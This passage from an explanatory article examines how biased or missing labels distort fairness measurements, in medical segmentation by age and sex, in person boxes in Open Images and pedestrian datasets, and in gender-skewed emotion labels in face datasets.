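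Experts could resolve much of this by outlining the same organs from scratch for perhaps 100 men and 100 women, then calculating real Dice scores with and without a correction for organ size. Until someone does this, Chen and colleagues' finding is a good reason to check TotalSegmentator's labels, but it does not show that the women's labels are worse.

### Breast tumours with two sets of outlines

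The expert outlines in MAMA-MIA allow a more direct comparison, but only by age, because all the patients are women. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) divides the patients into 349 young (up to about 40), 754 in a middle group and 400 older (from about 55).

The companion audit, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), first compared the automatic outlines with the expert ones. The average Dice score was 0.808 for young patients, 0.820 for the middle group and 0.861 for older patients. The audit also reports that young patients got a good automatic outline about 70% as often as older patients.

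That last figure depends on the definition of a good outline. Parikh and colleagues define it in one paper as an outline with a Dice score above 0.8 and in the other as one in the top quarter of all scores. Only the second definition fits the reported numbers. The two groups' rates of good outlines differ by 8.9 percentage points and their ratio is 0.699, so the rates must be about 21% for young patients and 30% for older ones. With an average Dice score of 0.861, far more of the older group's outlines would have scored above 0.8. Young patients were therefore less likely to get one of the best outlines, but this does not mean that 30% of them got a bad one.

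The age difference is real but small compared with the variation between patients. Age explains about 1% of the variance in Dice scores. The standard deviation within each age group is around 0.2, about four times the gap of 0.053 between young and older patients, so age is a poor predictor of the quality of a patient's outline. The age effect remained when Parikh and colleagues adjusted for the four collections that make up MAMA-MIA, but its size varied between them.

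The expert outlines, though called "gold", are not fully independent of the automatic ones. Garrucho and colleagues' experts made 1,095 of the 1,506 by correcting the automatic outline, and people tend to leave a proposed label alone if it looks plausible. The other 411 came from earlier studies, but 251 of those had been used to train the model that drew the automatic outlines. Both facts probably make the automatic outlines look more accurate than they would if compared with outlines drawn from scratch. If tumour edges are harder to see in young women, the experts also had less reason to move a proposed edge, and the automatic outlines of young women's tumours may be worse than they appear in the comparison.

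### Judging a model with flawed outlines

Parikh and colleagues then trained several models to outline tumours, always with 349 patients from each age group. The table gives the models' average Dice scores on scans that were not in their training data.

| Training outlines | Test outlines | Young | Middle | Older | Older minus young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.0399 |
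| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.0559 |
| Expert, but the best automatic outlines for young patients | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.0419 |
| Expert, but the best automatic outlines for older patients | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.0571 |
| Expert, same mix of easy and hard cases in each group | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.0361 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.0661 |

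These scores are lower than those of the automatic outlines, partly because the model that drew the automatic outlines worked inside a box that already contained the tumour, and because most of the expert outlines started as that model's drawings. Garrucho and colleagues' later model, which had to search the whole image, scored 0.762, close to the averages here.

The top two rows score the same model's predictions against different outlines. The fairness gap is 0.0399 against the expert outlines and 0.0559, or 40% larger, against the automatic ones. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect, in which flawed test labels distort the measured bias of a model. Switching to the automatic outlines lowered the score by 0.036 for young patients and by 0.020 for older ones. The drop was larger for young patients because the automatic outlines of their tumours contain more errors, and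 the model loses points for disagreeing with them.

Evaluating against biased labels can also hide a gap between groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 outlined face photographs, grouped by perceived gender, and deliberately shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. They kept the originals, so they could calculate both the true gap and the one a user of the altered dataset would see. They measured the overlap between two outlines as the area both cover divided by the area either covers.

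With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the visible gap was 11.4 percentage points and the true gap 5.5. With three quarters shrunk, the visible gap fell to 10.0 while the true gap rose to 17.0. By then the model had presumably learned to draw women's outlines too small, matching the damaged test labels. A developer who saw only the visible gap would conclude that the model had become fairer. When the researchers instead enlarged half of the women's outlines, the visible gap was about 8.3 points and the true gap about 1.7. Real annotators' errors are less uniform than these, so the sizes of the gaps matter less than the finding that the visible gap can overstate or understate the true one.

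Juni and colleagues found a different problem in CSpineSeg, where the test labels can be too similar to the model's own output. They trained a model on a mixture of expert outlines and pseudo-labels, as an ordinary user of the dataset would, and tested it on 76 scans. Its Dice score against expert outlines was 0.897. They then trained a separate model on expert outlines only, as the dataset's makers had done to produce their pseudo-labels. When they used this second model's outlines as the test labels, the first model's score rose to 0.973. The two models had learned from many of the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes, so comparing them overstated accuracy by nearly 8 Dice points.

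The change also affected the age comparison, but differently than in the breast scans. Against the expert outlines, the best and worst age groups differed by 2.7 Dice points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Against the machine's outlines, the difference shrank to 0.6 points and became significant (p = 0.026). Juni and colleagues explain that scores varied about a quarter as much within each group, which made a small difference easier to detect. That can only be part of the explanation, because the difference itself shrank by about the same factor. A reader who looked only at significance would think that the machine's outlines had exposed an age bias, when they had hidden most of the measured difference. Patients over 60 had the lowest scores against both sets of outlines, which Juni and colleagues attribute to wear in the neck.

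Scores did not differ significantly between women and men against either set (p = 0.997 and 0.718), although men's vertebrae and discs are 23–24% larger. The comparison covers one body part and 76 scans, and average scores were near 0.9 for everyone, but it uses expert outlines. The sex difference in TotalSegmentator was not measured against expert outlines.

### Training on automatic outlines

Parikh and colleagues trained a model only on MAMA-MIA's automatic outlines and tested it on the expert ones (bottom row of the table). Every age group scored lower than with expert training outlines, but the drop was 0.051 for the young group and only 0.025 for the older group. The fairness gap grew from 0.0399 to 0.0661, an increase of 66%.

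Young patients got a good outline at 87% of the older group's rate when the model was trained on expert outlines, and at 79% when it was trained on automatic ones. A common rule of thumb from US employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of unfair impact, so a developer who applied it would accept the model trained on expert outlines and reject the other.

Parikh and colleagues call this amplification. The new gap is also larger than the 0.053 gap in the automatic outlines, which suggests that the model added some bias to what it had learned. The gap could grow again if the model's outlines became the pseudo-labels for another dataset. The researchers warn about such pipelines but did not test a second round.

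The increase might be partly due to chance. Parikh and colleagues tested whether each model's gap differs from zero, but not whether the gaps of two models differ from each other. They also used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much retraining the same model would change the gap.

### Worse labels or harder cases

Parikh and colleagues conclude, mainly by elimination, that young patients' tumours are intrinsically harder to learn. They rule out a shortage of young patients because every group had 349. Poor automatic labels could explain only part of the difference, because a gap of 0.0399 remained when experts drew both the training and test outlines.

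They next checked whether the model depended on a few very good labels. They replaced expert outlines in the training data with automatic ones, but only where both radiologists who reviewed the automatic outline rated it "Good" and it was close to the expert's. The gap was 0.0419 when they replaced young patients' outlines and 0.0571 when they replaced older patients' outlines, and they describe it as stable.

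The figure of 0.0571 does not look stable. It is 43% above the baseline, a bigger rise than the 40% treated as important in the biased ruler experiment. It also arose oddly, because the older patients' score improved after they received the supposedly inferior labels. Chance may explain this, and if so, it could also explain some of the other changes in the table. In any case, the swap was a weak test of label quality because the outlines it exchanged were already nearly the same.

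They also checked whether young patients had more difficult cases. They gave each age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases, and the gap was still 0.0361. They infer that young patients' hard cases are of a different kind. But the sorting was crude because it relied on two radiologists' ratings of the automatic outlines, based on three images per scan. Garrucho and colleagues report that the two raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.39. Any case on which the raters disagreed counted as hard, so the hard group probably mixed mild and severe difficulty, and young patients may have had more of the severe cases.

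The tumour data support the conclusion to some extent. In the expert outlines, young patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. The Dice score favours large structures, so size alone should have given young patients an advantage. Parikh and colleagues also cite clinical research showing that younger women have more aggressive cancers and denser breast tissue, which can hide a tumour's edge. However, the age groups overlapped almost completely in the model's internal representations of the cases. They take this as support, but one would expect at least some separation if the model represented young patients' tumours as distinctly different.

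A competition based on the same dataset provides a more independent check. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*, report on 21 teams, 20 of which trained models to outline tumours. The teams used the 1,506 American scans for training, and the organisers tested the models on scans from hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Four clinicians made the test outlines by marking each tumour roughly, letting a tool extend the mark through the scan and then correcting the result, so these outlines did not start from the same automatic drawings as the American ones.

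The models' scores were broadly similar across age groups, between women before and after menopause, and across levels of breast density. The similarity across density levels counts against the most common explanation for why young patients' scans are harder. Scores were clearly lower for small tumours than for medium and large ones.

This weakens the case that the age gap is intrinsic but does not refute it. Only about 45 of the 516 women in the final test were under 40. If their scores vary as much as in the American data, their average is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, and the test could easily miss a gap of 0.04. Half of the final score also depended on how evenly a model performed across patient groups, with age, menopausal status and breast density counting equally, so teams had some reason to reduce the age gap.

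Images that are hard to outline may also have worse labels. If dense tissue hides the edge of a tumour from the model, it probably hides it from the expert too, which would make the expert outlines of young patients' tumours less accurate. Parikh and colleagues' experiments cannot detect this because they treat the expert outlines as correct. The later face study has a similar problem. It adapts confident learning to find suspect outlines without a reference, but a model can disagree with a label because the label is wrong or because the image is hard.

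Having several experts outline the same scans without seeing an automatic version could separate the effect of uncertain labels from that of harder tumours. If the experts disagreed more about young women's tumours than about older women's, uncertain labels would explain some of the gap in model performance. If they agreed equally well about both and models still did worse for young women, the case for harder tumours would be much stronger. MAMA-MIA has only one expert outline per scan, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

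## People missed or misdescribed in photographs

A medical scan usually shows one known patient, but a photograph may show a crowd, and annotators have to find each person before they can describe them. They miss some people and label others with the wrong gender or age.

### How Open Images lost people

Open Images is a Google collection of about 9 million photographs. It has boxes for 600 classes of object, including five for people: person, man, woman, boy and girl. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) traced how the labelling process left some people without a box.

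First, an image classifier proposed classes that might appear in the photograph. An annotator then confirmed or rejected each proposed class but did not look for others. Another annotator then drew boxes for only the most specific confirmed classes. If the confirmed classes were "car" and "limousine", the annotator boxed every limousine and ignored all other cars. "Man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" are all more specific than "person", so once an annotator had confirmed one of them, nobody drew boxes for "person".

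Google chose this method because drawing boxes around everything in so many photographs would be a huge task. The records show which classes may lack boxes, so careful users can allow for the gaps. But if a developer merges the five classes to train a detector for people in general, some people in the photographs will still have no box.

In one photograph, an annotator confirmed the labels "person", "woman" and "suit". The next annotator boxed the women and the suits but not the men wearing the suits. In another image, where "man" was confirmed but "woman" was not, the women were left without boxes. In a third, the classifier proposed "man", "person" and "girl", and the annotator rejected "girl", presumably because the female subject was an adult. The classifier had not proposed "woman", so she got no box, even though "person" had been confirmed.

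People could be left without boxes even when the classifier proposed all the right classes. An annotator confirmed "girl" for a photograph of several people of similar age, but the annotator who drew the boxes thought that only two of them were girls, so the others got no boxes. Someone whose gender is not obvious might also be left out because they fit none of the four specific classes. Some omissions match social expectations. In a wedding photograph, the bride has a box but the groom does not, and in a military photograph, a woman in uniform has none.

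Disagreements about age lead to more missing boxes in images labelled "girl" or "woman" than in those labelled "man" or "boy". Schumann and colleagues suspect this is because English speakers often call adult women girls but rarely call adult men boys. An annotator who takes "girl" to mean a child will reject it for a woman of 25, and she then gets a box only if the classifier also proposed "woman". If the first annotator accepts the looser meaning and the second does not, "girl" stays on the image but the woman gets no box.

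### What the repair found

Schumann and colleagues relabelled 100,000 of the images and released the result as MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People). Annotators first boxed every person under a single class, then recorded each person's perceived gender presentation (predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown) and perceived age (young, middle, older or unknown). Uncertainty about someone's gender or age could therefore no longer lead annotators to leave that person unboxed.

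Of the 100,000 images, 30,474 gained at least one box. The total number of boxes rose from 357,870 to 454,331, so about 21% of the people in the new set had been missing from the old one. The table covers the 70,000 training images, for which annotators had followed the "most specific class" rule. The last column is the increase divided by the new count.

| Perceived group | Original boxes | MIAP boxes | Share missing before |
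|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 67,979 | 83,004 | 18% |
| Masculine | 127,468 | 141,300 | 10% |
| Gender unknown | 99,248 | 138,861 | 29% |
| Young | 16,634 | 22,621 | 26% |
| Middle or older | 178,813 | 197,355 | 9% |
| Age unknown | 99,248 | 143,189 | 31% |
| Everyone | 294,695 | 363,165 | 19% |

Women were missing almost twice as often as men, and young people almost three times as often as adults. These shares are approximate because they come from comparing totals rather than individual boxes. Schumann and colleagues counted original boxes labelled "woman" as feminine and middle-aged, "girl" as feminine and young, and "person" as unknown. A woman whose original box was labelled only "person" therefore counts as missing from the feminine group. Adult women whom annotators had boxed as "girl" inflate the original count of young people, so the true share of missing children may be higher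 than 26%.

In the other 30,000 images, which Google sets aside for validation and testing, annotators had drawn boxes for every confirmed class, including "person". The same calculation gives 53% for people labelled feminine and 52% for those labelled masculine, but many of these people already had a "person" box. The overall share of missing people was 31%, higher than in the training images, so the "most specific class" rule cannot be the only cause of missing boxes.

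Schumann and colleagues also measured how strongly each group was associated with images that had missing boxes, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

The score is 0 if two things occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. For each group, Schumann and colleagues took the score for images with missing boxes and subtracted the score for images without. Suppose 30 of 100 images have missing boxes and 40 show a woman, including 20 of those with missing boxes. The scores are 0.32 with missing boxes and −0.21 without, a difference of 0.53. The measured differences were 0.365 for feminine, 0.251 for masculine, 0.236 for young, 0.156 for middle and 0.155 for older. They concluded that age mattered least. But the formula gives rare combinations lower scores when the link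 is equally strong, and young people are rare in the dataset, so the figure for young people probably understates the problem.

MIAP includes only images for which an annotator had already confirmed at least one of the five classes, so people are still missing if the classifier overlooked everyone in their photograph.

About 40% of the people in MIAP have the age label "unknown". *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) reports that internal reviewers questioned why nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown" in a Google dataset that appears to be MIAP. The dataset's makers attributed this to small boxes, since 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image. Any comparison between age groups leaves these people out, and they are probably the hardest to detect.

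### Children in street scenes

Missing and small boxes also affect tests of pedestrian detectors, the software that driverless cars use to find people on the road. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street photographs. The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The detector that was most accurate for adults missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. Miss rates for women and men differed by only about one percentage point overall, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

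Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, also found an age gap in older detectors. Of the 33 tested on the INRIA dataset of city photographs, the best 24 all missed children more often than adults, about 1.4 times as often on average. But only about 40 of the 589 boxes (7%) showed children, and Brandão assigned all the age labels alone.

Li and colleagues had more data, but still only 591 boxes for children, compared with 19,524 for adults. Two annotators added perceived age and gender to the datasets' existing boxes. The study included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them.

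Annotators could assign a gender label to only 16,070 boxes, compared with 20,115 for age. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, the published miss rates imply that the detectors missed about 38% of the people without a gender label and 21% of those with one. Comparisons between women and men therefore leave out many of the people whom detectors miss most often.

**Missing boxes could make the gap look too small.** A miss rate counts only people whom annotators boxed, so a child without a box never counts as missed. Li and colleagues' detectors missed about 259 of the 591 children on average. If annotators had overlooked another 100 children, and the detectors would have missed 70 of them, the true miss rate would be 47.6% instead of 43.9%. The test's 50-pixel height limit has a similar effect. A 1.1-metre child drops below it at about 65% of the distance at which a 1.7-metre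 adult does, so the test keeps distant adults while excluding children standing beside them.

Badly drawn boxes could make the gap in miss rates between children and adults look too large. A detection counts only if the area shared by the annotator's box and the detector's box is more than half of the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator drew a box 8 pixels too far to the left and the detector found the person exactly. For an adult whose box is 40 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.67 and the detection counts. For a child whose box is 20 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.43 and the child counts as missed.

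If annotators also overlooked children in the training images, the detectors may have learned to treat small figures as background. The gap in detection would then be real, but the missing labels would be one of its causes.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because their bounding boxes are small. In their data, neither children's boxes nor undetected boxes exceeded 400 by 200 pixels. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because they did not compare children with adults whose boxes are equally small. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues more generally that a small set of real photographs cannot separate such factors, including distance from the car.

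### Has anyone counted the missing children?

Nobody appears to have measured missing boxes by age in street scenes. The closest evidence comes from KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 of its images for *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). Several annotators searched each image for people. For every box, 11 annotators then judged whether it showed a real person and 11 judged what the person was doing.

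The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Among people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the areas that KITTI marks as unlabelled, the researchers found 228 whom the original annotators had overlooked and 156 with badly fitting boxes. Without the height limit, they found 341 overlooked pedestrians and 173 badly fitting boxes. Of the overlooked pedestrians, 250 (73%) were less than 40 pixels tall, compared with only 59 (34%) of those with badly fitting boxes.

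Because annotators mostly overlook small figures, they probably overlook children more often than adults, but the study reports results by height, not age. The same group's larger relabelling of four datasets, published in 2026, does not report missing boxes by age either. After experts checked its new KITTI labels, Penquitt and colleagues estimated that 11.6% of visible objects were still missing, down from 41.5% in the original labels.

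A researcher could add perceived age to the corrected KITTI boxes and compare how many children and adults the original annotators overlooked. The smallest figures would be hard to classify, because a nearby child and a more distant adult can have the same height in pixels. The corrected labels also define pedestrians as people who are standing, walking or running, which excludes toddlers in pushchairs.

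Deleting the doubtful boxes is tempting but may remove the wrong people. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied EuroCity Persons, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used. They scored each box by how much annotators would disagree about whether it shows a person:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |s − ½|

Here u is the share of annotators who cannot tell, and s is the share of "yes" among the rest. If five of ten annotators answer "yes", three "no" and two cannot tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.125 = 0.8. Schwirten and colleagues used a model to predict these answers rather than collecting them for every box. Removing training boxes with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more improved the detector, except for people who were largely hidden, because the removed boxes included many of them. Distance also makes a figure ambiguous, so the same filter may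 remove a disproportionate number of children, but the study did not check this.

### When the gender or age label is wrong

All these comparisons rely on gender and age labels, which can also be wrong. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used models to estimate the age and gender of the faces in ImageNet. They first tested the models on APPA-REAL, a set of faces whose ages people had guessed, with an average of 38 guesses per face. The test therefore measured how close the age model came to people's guesses, not to the true ages.

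The first four columns of the table give their results. The last column gives the calculated effect of the errors on an audit. The calculation assumes that another model's error rate is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, that there are equal numbers of women and men, and that the gender model's errors are unrelated to the other model's.

| Apparent age | Average age error (years) | Gender correct, males | Gender correct, females | How a 10-point gap would appear |
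|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 8.8 | 79% | 76% | 5.5 points |
| 15–29 | 3.6 | 96% | 90% | 8.6 points |
| 30–44 | 4.7 | 100% | 92% | 9.2 points |
| 45–59 | 4.8 | 100% | 91% | 9.2 points |
| 60 and over | 8.4 | 85% | 80% | 6.5 points |

The measured gap between the groups shrinks because some people in each group are mislabeled and belong in the other. For children, it falls by almost half. An auditor who relied on these labels might conclude that a model is fairer to girls or older women than it is.

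The gender model's errors also depended on skin colour. On a second test set, it classified all the men correctly but only 69% of the women with darker skin.

Dulhanty and Wong then applied the models to the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They estimated that 41.6% of the faces were female and 1.7% belonged to people over 60. If the gender model was as accurate on ImageNet as on APPA-REAL, the true share of women would be about 43.5%. The estimate for older people is harder to correct because the age model, with an average error of eight years, can easily place a 63-year-old in the next younger group. Dulhanty and Wong warned that their labels were biased and published them as a baseline for better models.

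In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 13,900 ImageNet photographs of people by perceived gender, skin colour and age. They did not use models for this because a biased model is a poor tool for measuring bias. They excluded workers who did badly on test questions, and accepted a label only if at least two workers, and at least half of those who saw the image, agreed on it. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images. For the category "birth", 58.2% of the images got the gender label "unsure", because they show newborn babies.

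Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the labels because a wrong gender, age or skin colour can distress the person in the photograph, and they could not rule out mistakes. They proposed a website that would give users a selection of images balanced by gender, skin colour or age without revealing the label of any image. To make the labels harder to work out, the website would also leave out 10% of the images from the smallest group. Withholding the labels protects the people in the photographs, but it prevents outsiders from checking the labels for errors. The published version of MIAP has a similar restriction. Everyone labelled "young" has the gender label "unknown", so nobody can use the dataset to compare girls with boys.

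### Asking people instead of guessing

In some newer datasets, the subjects report their own age and gender. One is Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants introduced in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021). According to *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), it has 45,186 videos from five US cities, with participants aged 18 to 85. Very few of the videos show people who chose "other" or preferred not to state their gender.

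Self-reported labels let researchers measure how often software misjudges gender. On Casual Conversations, gender models were most accurate for people over 45. Dulhanty and Wong's model was also very accurate for people aged 45 to 59 but less accurate for those over 60, so a single group for everyone over 45 could hide a decline at the oldest ages.

Sony AI's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark) covers many more countries. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Participants consented to the use of their pictures and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age group, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. The dataset is only for testing models, not training them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the 2025 paper about FHIBE, compares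 the dataset with 27 earlier ones and notes that COCO and MIAP contain no self-reported information about their subjects.

Self-reports can contain mistakes too, and Sony AI checked them by hand for systematic errors. They also differ from perceived labels, which record how subjects look to annotators. If a detector fails on people with long hair and skirts, how the subjects look may matter more than how they identify. A study of whether annotators see older women as younger than they are, or read their emotions differently, needs the subjects' true age.

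Many new datasets still rely on guesses about the people pictured. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) added labels for perceived sex and ethnicity to a widely used set of face-detection photographs. They checked the labels by testing whether faces that a computer classed as similar had the same label. This check can catch careless errors but not mistakes that annotators share.

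Self-reported data are also scarcest for the groups with the largest label errors. Older people are under-represented in FHIBE, and both FHIBE and Casual Conversations include only adults, so researchers cannot use either to measure how often annotators misjudge a child's age or gender, or to test whether pedestrian detectors miss children because of their labels.

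## Emotion labels for women and men, young and old

Annotators may label more women than men "happy" because more of the women in a dataset are smiling, or because they read the same smile as happier on a woman. Suppose that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are smiling, and that annotators label 90% of smiling faces and 10% of other faces "happy", whatever the person's gender. They will then label 58 women and 42 men "happy". The second cause could produce the same totals even if equal numbers of women and men were smiling.

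Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, cite psychological studies in which people saw women's faces as happier than men's even when the smiles were equally strong, and detected anger faster on men's faces.

### Comparing faces that make the same movements

Chen and Joo wanted a measure of the smile that does not depend on anyone's impression of the whole face. They used action units (AUs), a standard catalogue of small facial movements. AU6 raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. By the catalogue's definition, a happy expression combines the two. Chen and Joo call happiness labels unbiased if

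P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

for every combination of the two movements. In words, women and men whose faces make the same movements should be equally likely to get the label. In the invented example, the probability is 90% for smiling women and smiling men and 10% for everyone else, so the test correctly finds no bias.

The test covered five datasets. KDEF and CFD are small laboratory collections of posed expressions. ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet contain faces from the web. People labelled about 420,000 of AffectNet's faces, and a model trained on their labels then labelled roughly 540,000 more. The program OpenFace detected the facial movements. A second program guessed gender in ExpW and AffectNet, which had no gender labels.

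The table shows the percentage of faces with the label "happy".

| Dataset | Both movements, men | Both movements, women | Only AU12, men | Only AU12, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8 | 77.1 | too few | too few |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| ExpW | 80.1 | 87.0 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| RAF-DB | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| AffectNet, labels by people | 77.8 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
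| AffectNet, labels by a model | 90.7 | 93.4 | 81.1 | 87.3 |

Every gap in the web collections is statistically significant and favours women. In ExpW and AffectNet, the gap is wider for smiles that only raise the lip corners, perhaps because these are more ambiguous. In RAF-DB, it is narrower for these smiles.

The model that labelled the rest of AffectNet learned the bias too. For full smiles, it narrowed the gap to 2.7 points. For faces with neither movement, it labelled 23.6% of women and 15.1% of men happy, a gap more than twice as wide as in the human labels (12.5% and 8.6%).

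Neither laboratory set shows a significant difference. Chen and Joo think this is because experts vet such photographs carefully. A simpler reason may be that a laboratory label mostly records which expression the person was posing, so views of women had little chance to affect it. The sets are also small. CFD's result for full smiles is compatible with any gap from about −7 to +8 points, calculated from its p-value.

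Annotators labelled men "angry" more often than women. A lowered brow (AU4) is part of the definition of an angry expression. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, annotators labelled 28.7% of men and 11.2% of women angry. The figures were 29.5% and 6.1% in RAF-DB, and 14.5% and 12.6% in ExpW, where the difference was not significant. Chen and Joo found no comparable bias for other emotions, but some are too rare to test well. Fear and disgust each make up about 1% of AffectNet's manual labels.

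### Testing the comparison

The argument depends on OpenFace detecting movements equally well in women and men. Chen and Joo checked this on 24,600 photographs in which experts had recorded the movements. OpenFace was right about AU12 for 88.7% of men and 88.5% of women, and its accuracy for AU6 was also nearly equal.

Even with equal accuracy for men and women, OpenFace's errors could account for part of the gap in happy labels. Its F1 score for AU12 was 0.830 for men and 0.866 for women, which together with the accuracy implies that it correctly found a smile on about 28% of the men's faces and 37% of the women's. Because fewer men were smiling, false alarms make up a larger share of their detected smiles. If false alarms and misses were equally common, about 17% of the men with a detected smile were not smiling, compared with 13% of the women. Even perfectly fair annotators would then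 label fewer of these men happy, which could create a gap of up to 3.6 points. The measured gaps among all faces with a detected AU12 were 8.2 points in AffectNet's manual labels, 9.1 in ExpW and 7.4 in RAF-DB, so by this estimate detection errors explain at most half of each gap.

Errors in the gender guesses are a smaller worry. The program was right for 94.5% of its own test faces, and random mistakes at that rate would shrink a gap by about a tenth. Mistakes could create a gap only if they depended on the expression, for example if the program tended to mistake cheerful-looking men for women. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap, because RAF-DB came with its own gender labels and has a similar one.

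Annotators also react to more than the two movements. An open laugh or a birthday cake in the background is a fair reason to choose "happy", and web photographs of women may show these more often. Chen and Joo partly addressed this by comparing faces at every strength of the two movements, and large differences remained in ExpW and AffectNet.

The evidence on anger is weaker. OpenFace initially recognised a lowered brow correctly for 85.4% of men and 92.8% of women. Chen and Joo then set separate thresholds to equalise accuracy, which reduced the women's figure to 85.5%. If this counted more relaxed female faces as frowning, the share of "frowning" women labelled "angry" would fall for a reason unrelated to annotators. Chen and Joo could not check two of the four movements that define anger, because the expert records omit them. They also held only one of the four fixed at a time, so men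 with lowered brows may have tightened their lips more often than women with lowered brows.

### Younger and older faces

Chen and Joo repeated the happiness test by age. Among AffectNet faces with both movements, annotators labelled 83.7% of people under 40 as happy, compared with 78.4% of older people. The figures for ExpW were 83.3% and 78.5%.

In RAF-DB, the pattern is reversed when ages are divided into narrower groups, with 90.3% for people aged 40 to 69 and 85.7% for those aged 20 to 39. The paper's two-group comparison for RAF-DB has a higher figure for younger people, but its columns are probably swapped. It lists 43.8% of faces under 40 as happy, which is higher than the share in either of the two age groups that make up the under-40s (37.9% and 34.0%).

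The age results also call for caution because a program guessed the ages in ExpW and AffectNet, and the paper reports no check of OpenFace by age. OpenFace might mistake permanent wrinkles around the eyes for a raised cheek and so count some unsmiling older faces as smiling. The laboratory sets cannot settle this, as only 26 of CFD's 1,207 images appear to show someone over 40.

Age may also affect judgements of women and men differently, as it did for personality ratings in a set of short videos. According to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), annotators who compared two people tended to favour the older man on most traits but the younger woman on nearly all of them. If emotion labels follow the same pattern, an age comparison that pools women and men would hide part of the effect.

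### What a model learns from biased labels

To find out whether the bias matters in practice, Chen and Joo trained a model on ExpW and tested it on CFD. They chose the test faces so that 36.3% of the women and 36.3% of the men were happy. The model labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy.

They then changed the training labels. For each combination of movements, they switched randomly chosen men from "not happy" to "happy" and randomly chosen women from "happy" to "not happy" until the same share of men and women was labeled happy. A model trained on the new labels classified 36.6% of women and 36.0% of men as happy, so the gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5.

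Relabelling may not explain all of the improvement. The second model learned from a subset with equal numbers of women and men for each combination of movements, so the mix of images had changed along with the labels. Chance also affects the size of the gap. When Chen and Joo trained the unmodified model five times on 20,000 images, the gap averaged 5.9 points but varied by about 3.5 points between runs.

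Switching labels at random makes some individual labels wrong, and Chen and Joo would rather not train on altered data. Their alternative leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty during training. The procedure picks three faces, A, B and C, where A and B make the same movements and C makes different ones. It then calculates

penalty = max(0, d(A, B)² − d(A, C)² + α)

where d is the distance between two faces in the model's internal representation and α is a margin. Suppose A is a smiling man, B a smiling woman and C an unsmiling man. If d(A, B)² is 0.5, d(A, C)² is 0.6 and α is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the two smiling faces closer together. Training minimises the ordinary error plus λ times this penalty. A larger λ makes the model follow the movements more and the recorded labels less.

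The method reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6, while four existing methods for reducing bias left gaps of 2.9 to 7.6 points. With a smaller model and 8,000 training images, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 2.8. For anger it fell from 6.4 to 1.8, only slightly better than the 2.1 from the best existing method. All these results come from posed photographs, and any bias in OpenFace would pass into the model through the penalty.

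### What the author felt and what readers see

Action units describe facial movements but not what the person feels. With text, researchers can ask the writer what they felt, and the answers often differ from those of outside annotators. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who organised a funeral service for an aunt. Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer was proud.

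*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared people's emotion labels for their own social-media posts with labels from other people and from five language models. The 123 writers labelled their 729 posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Measured against the writers' labels, the average F1 score was about 0.3 for other people and 0.40 for the language models. Merging the categories into seven broad groups raised the scores to about 0.46 and 0.54, so confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement explains only part of the disagreement.

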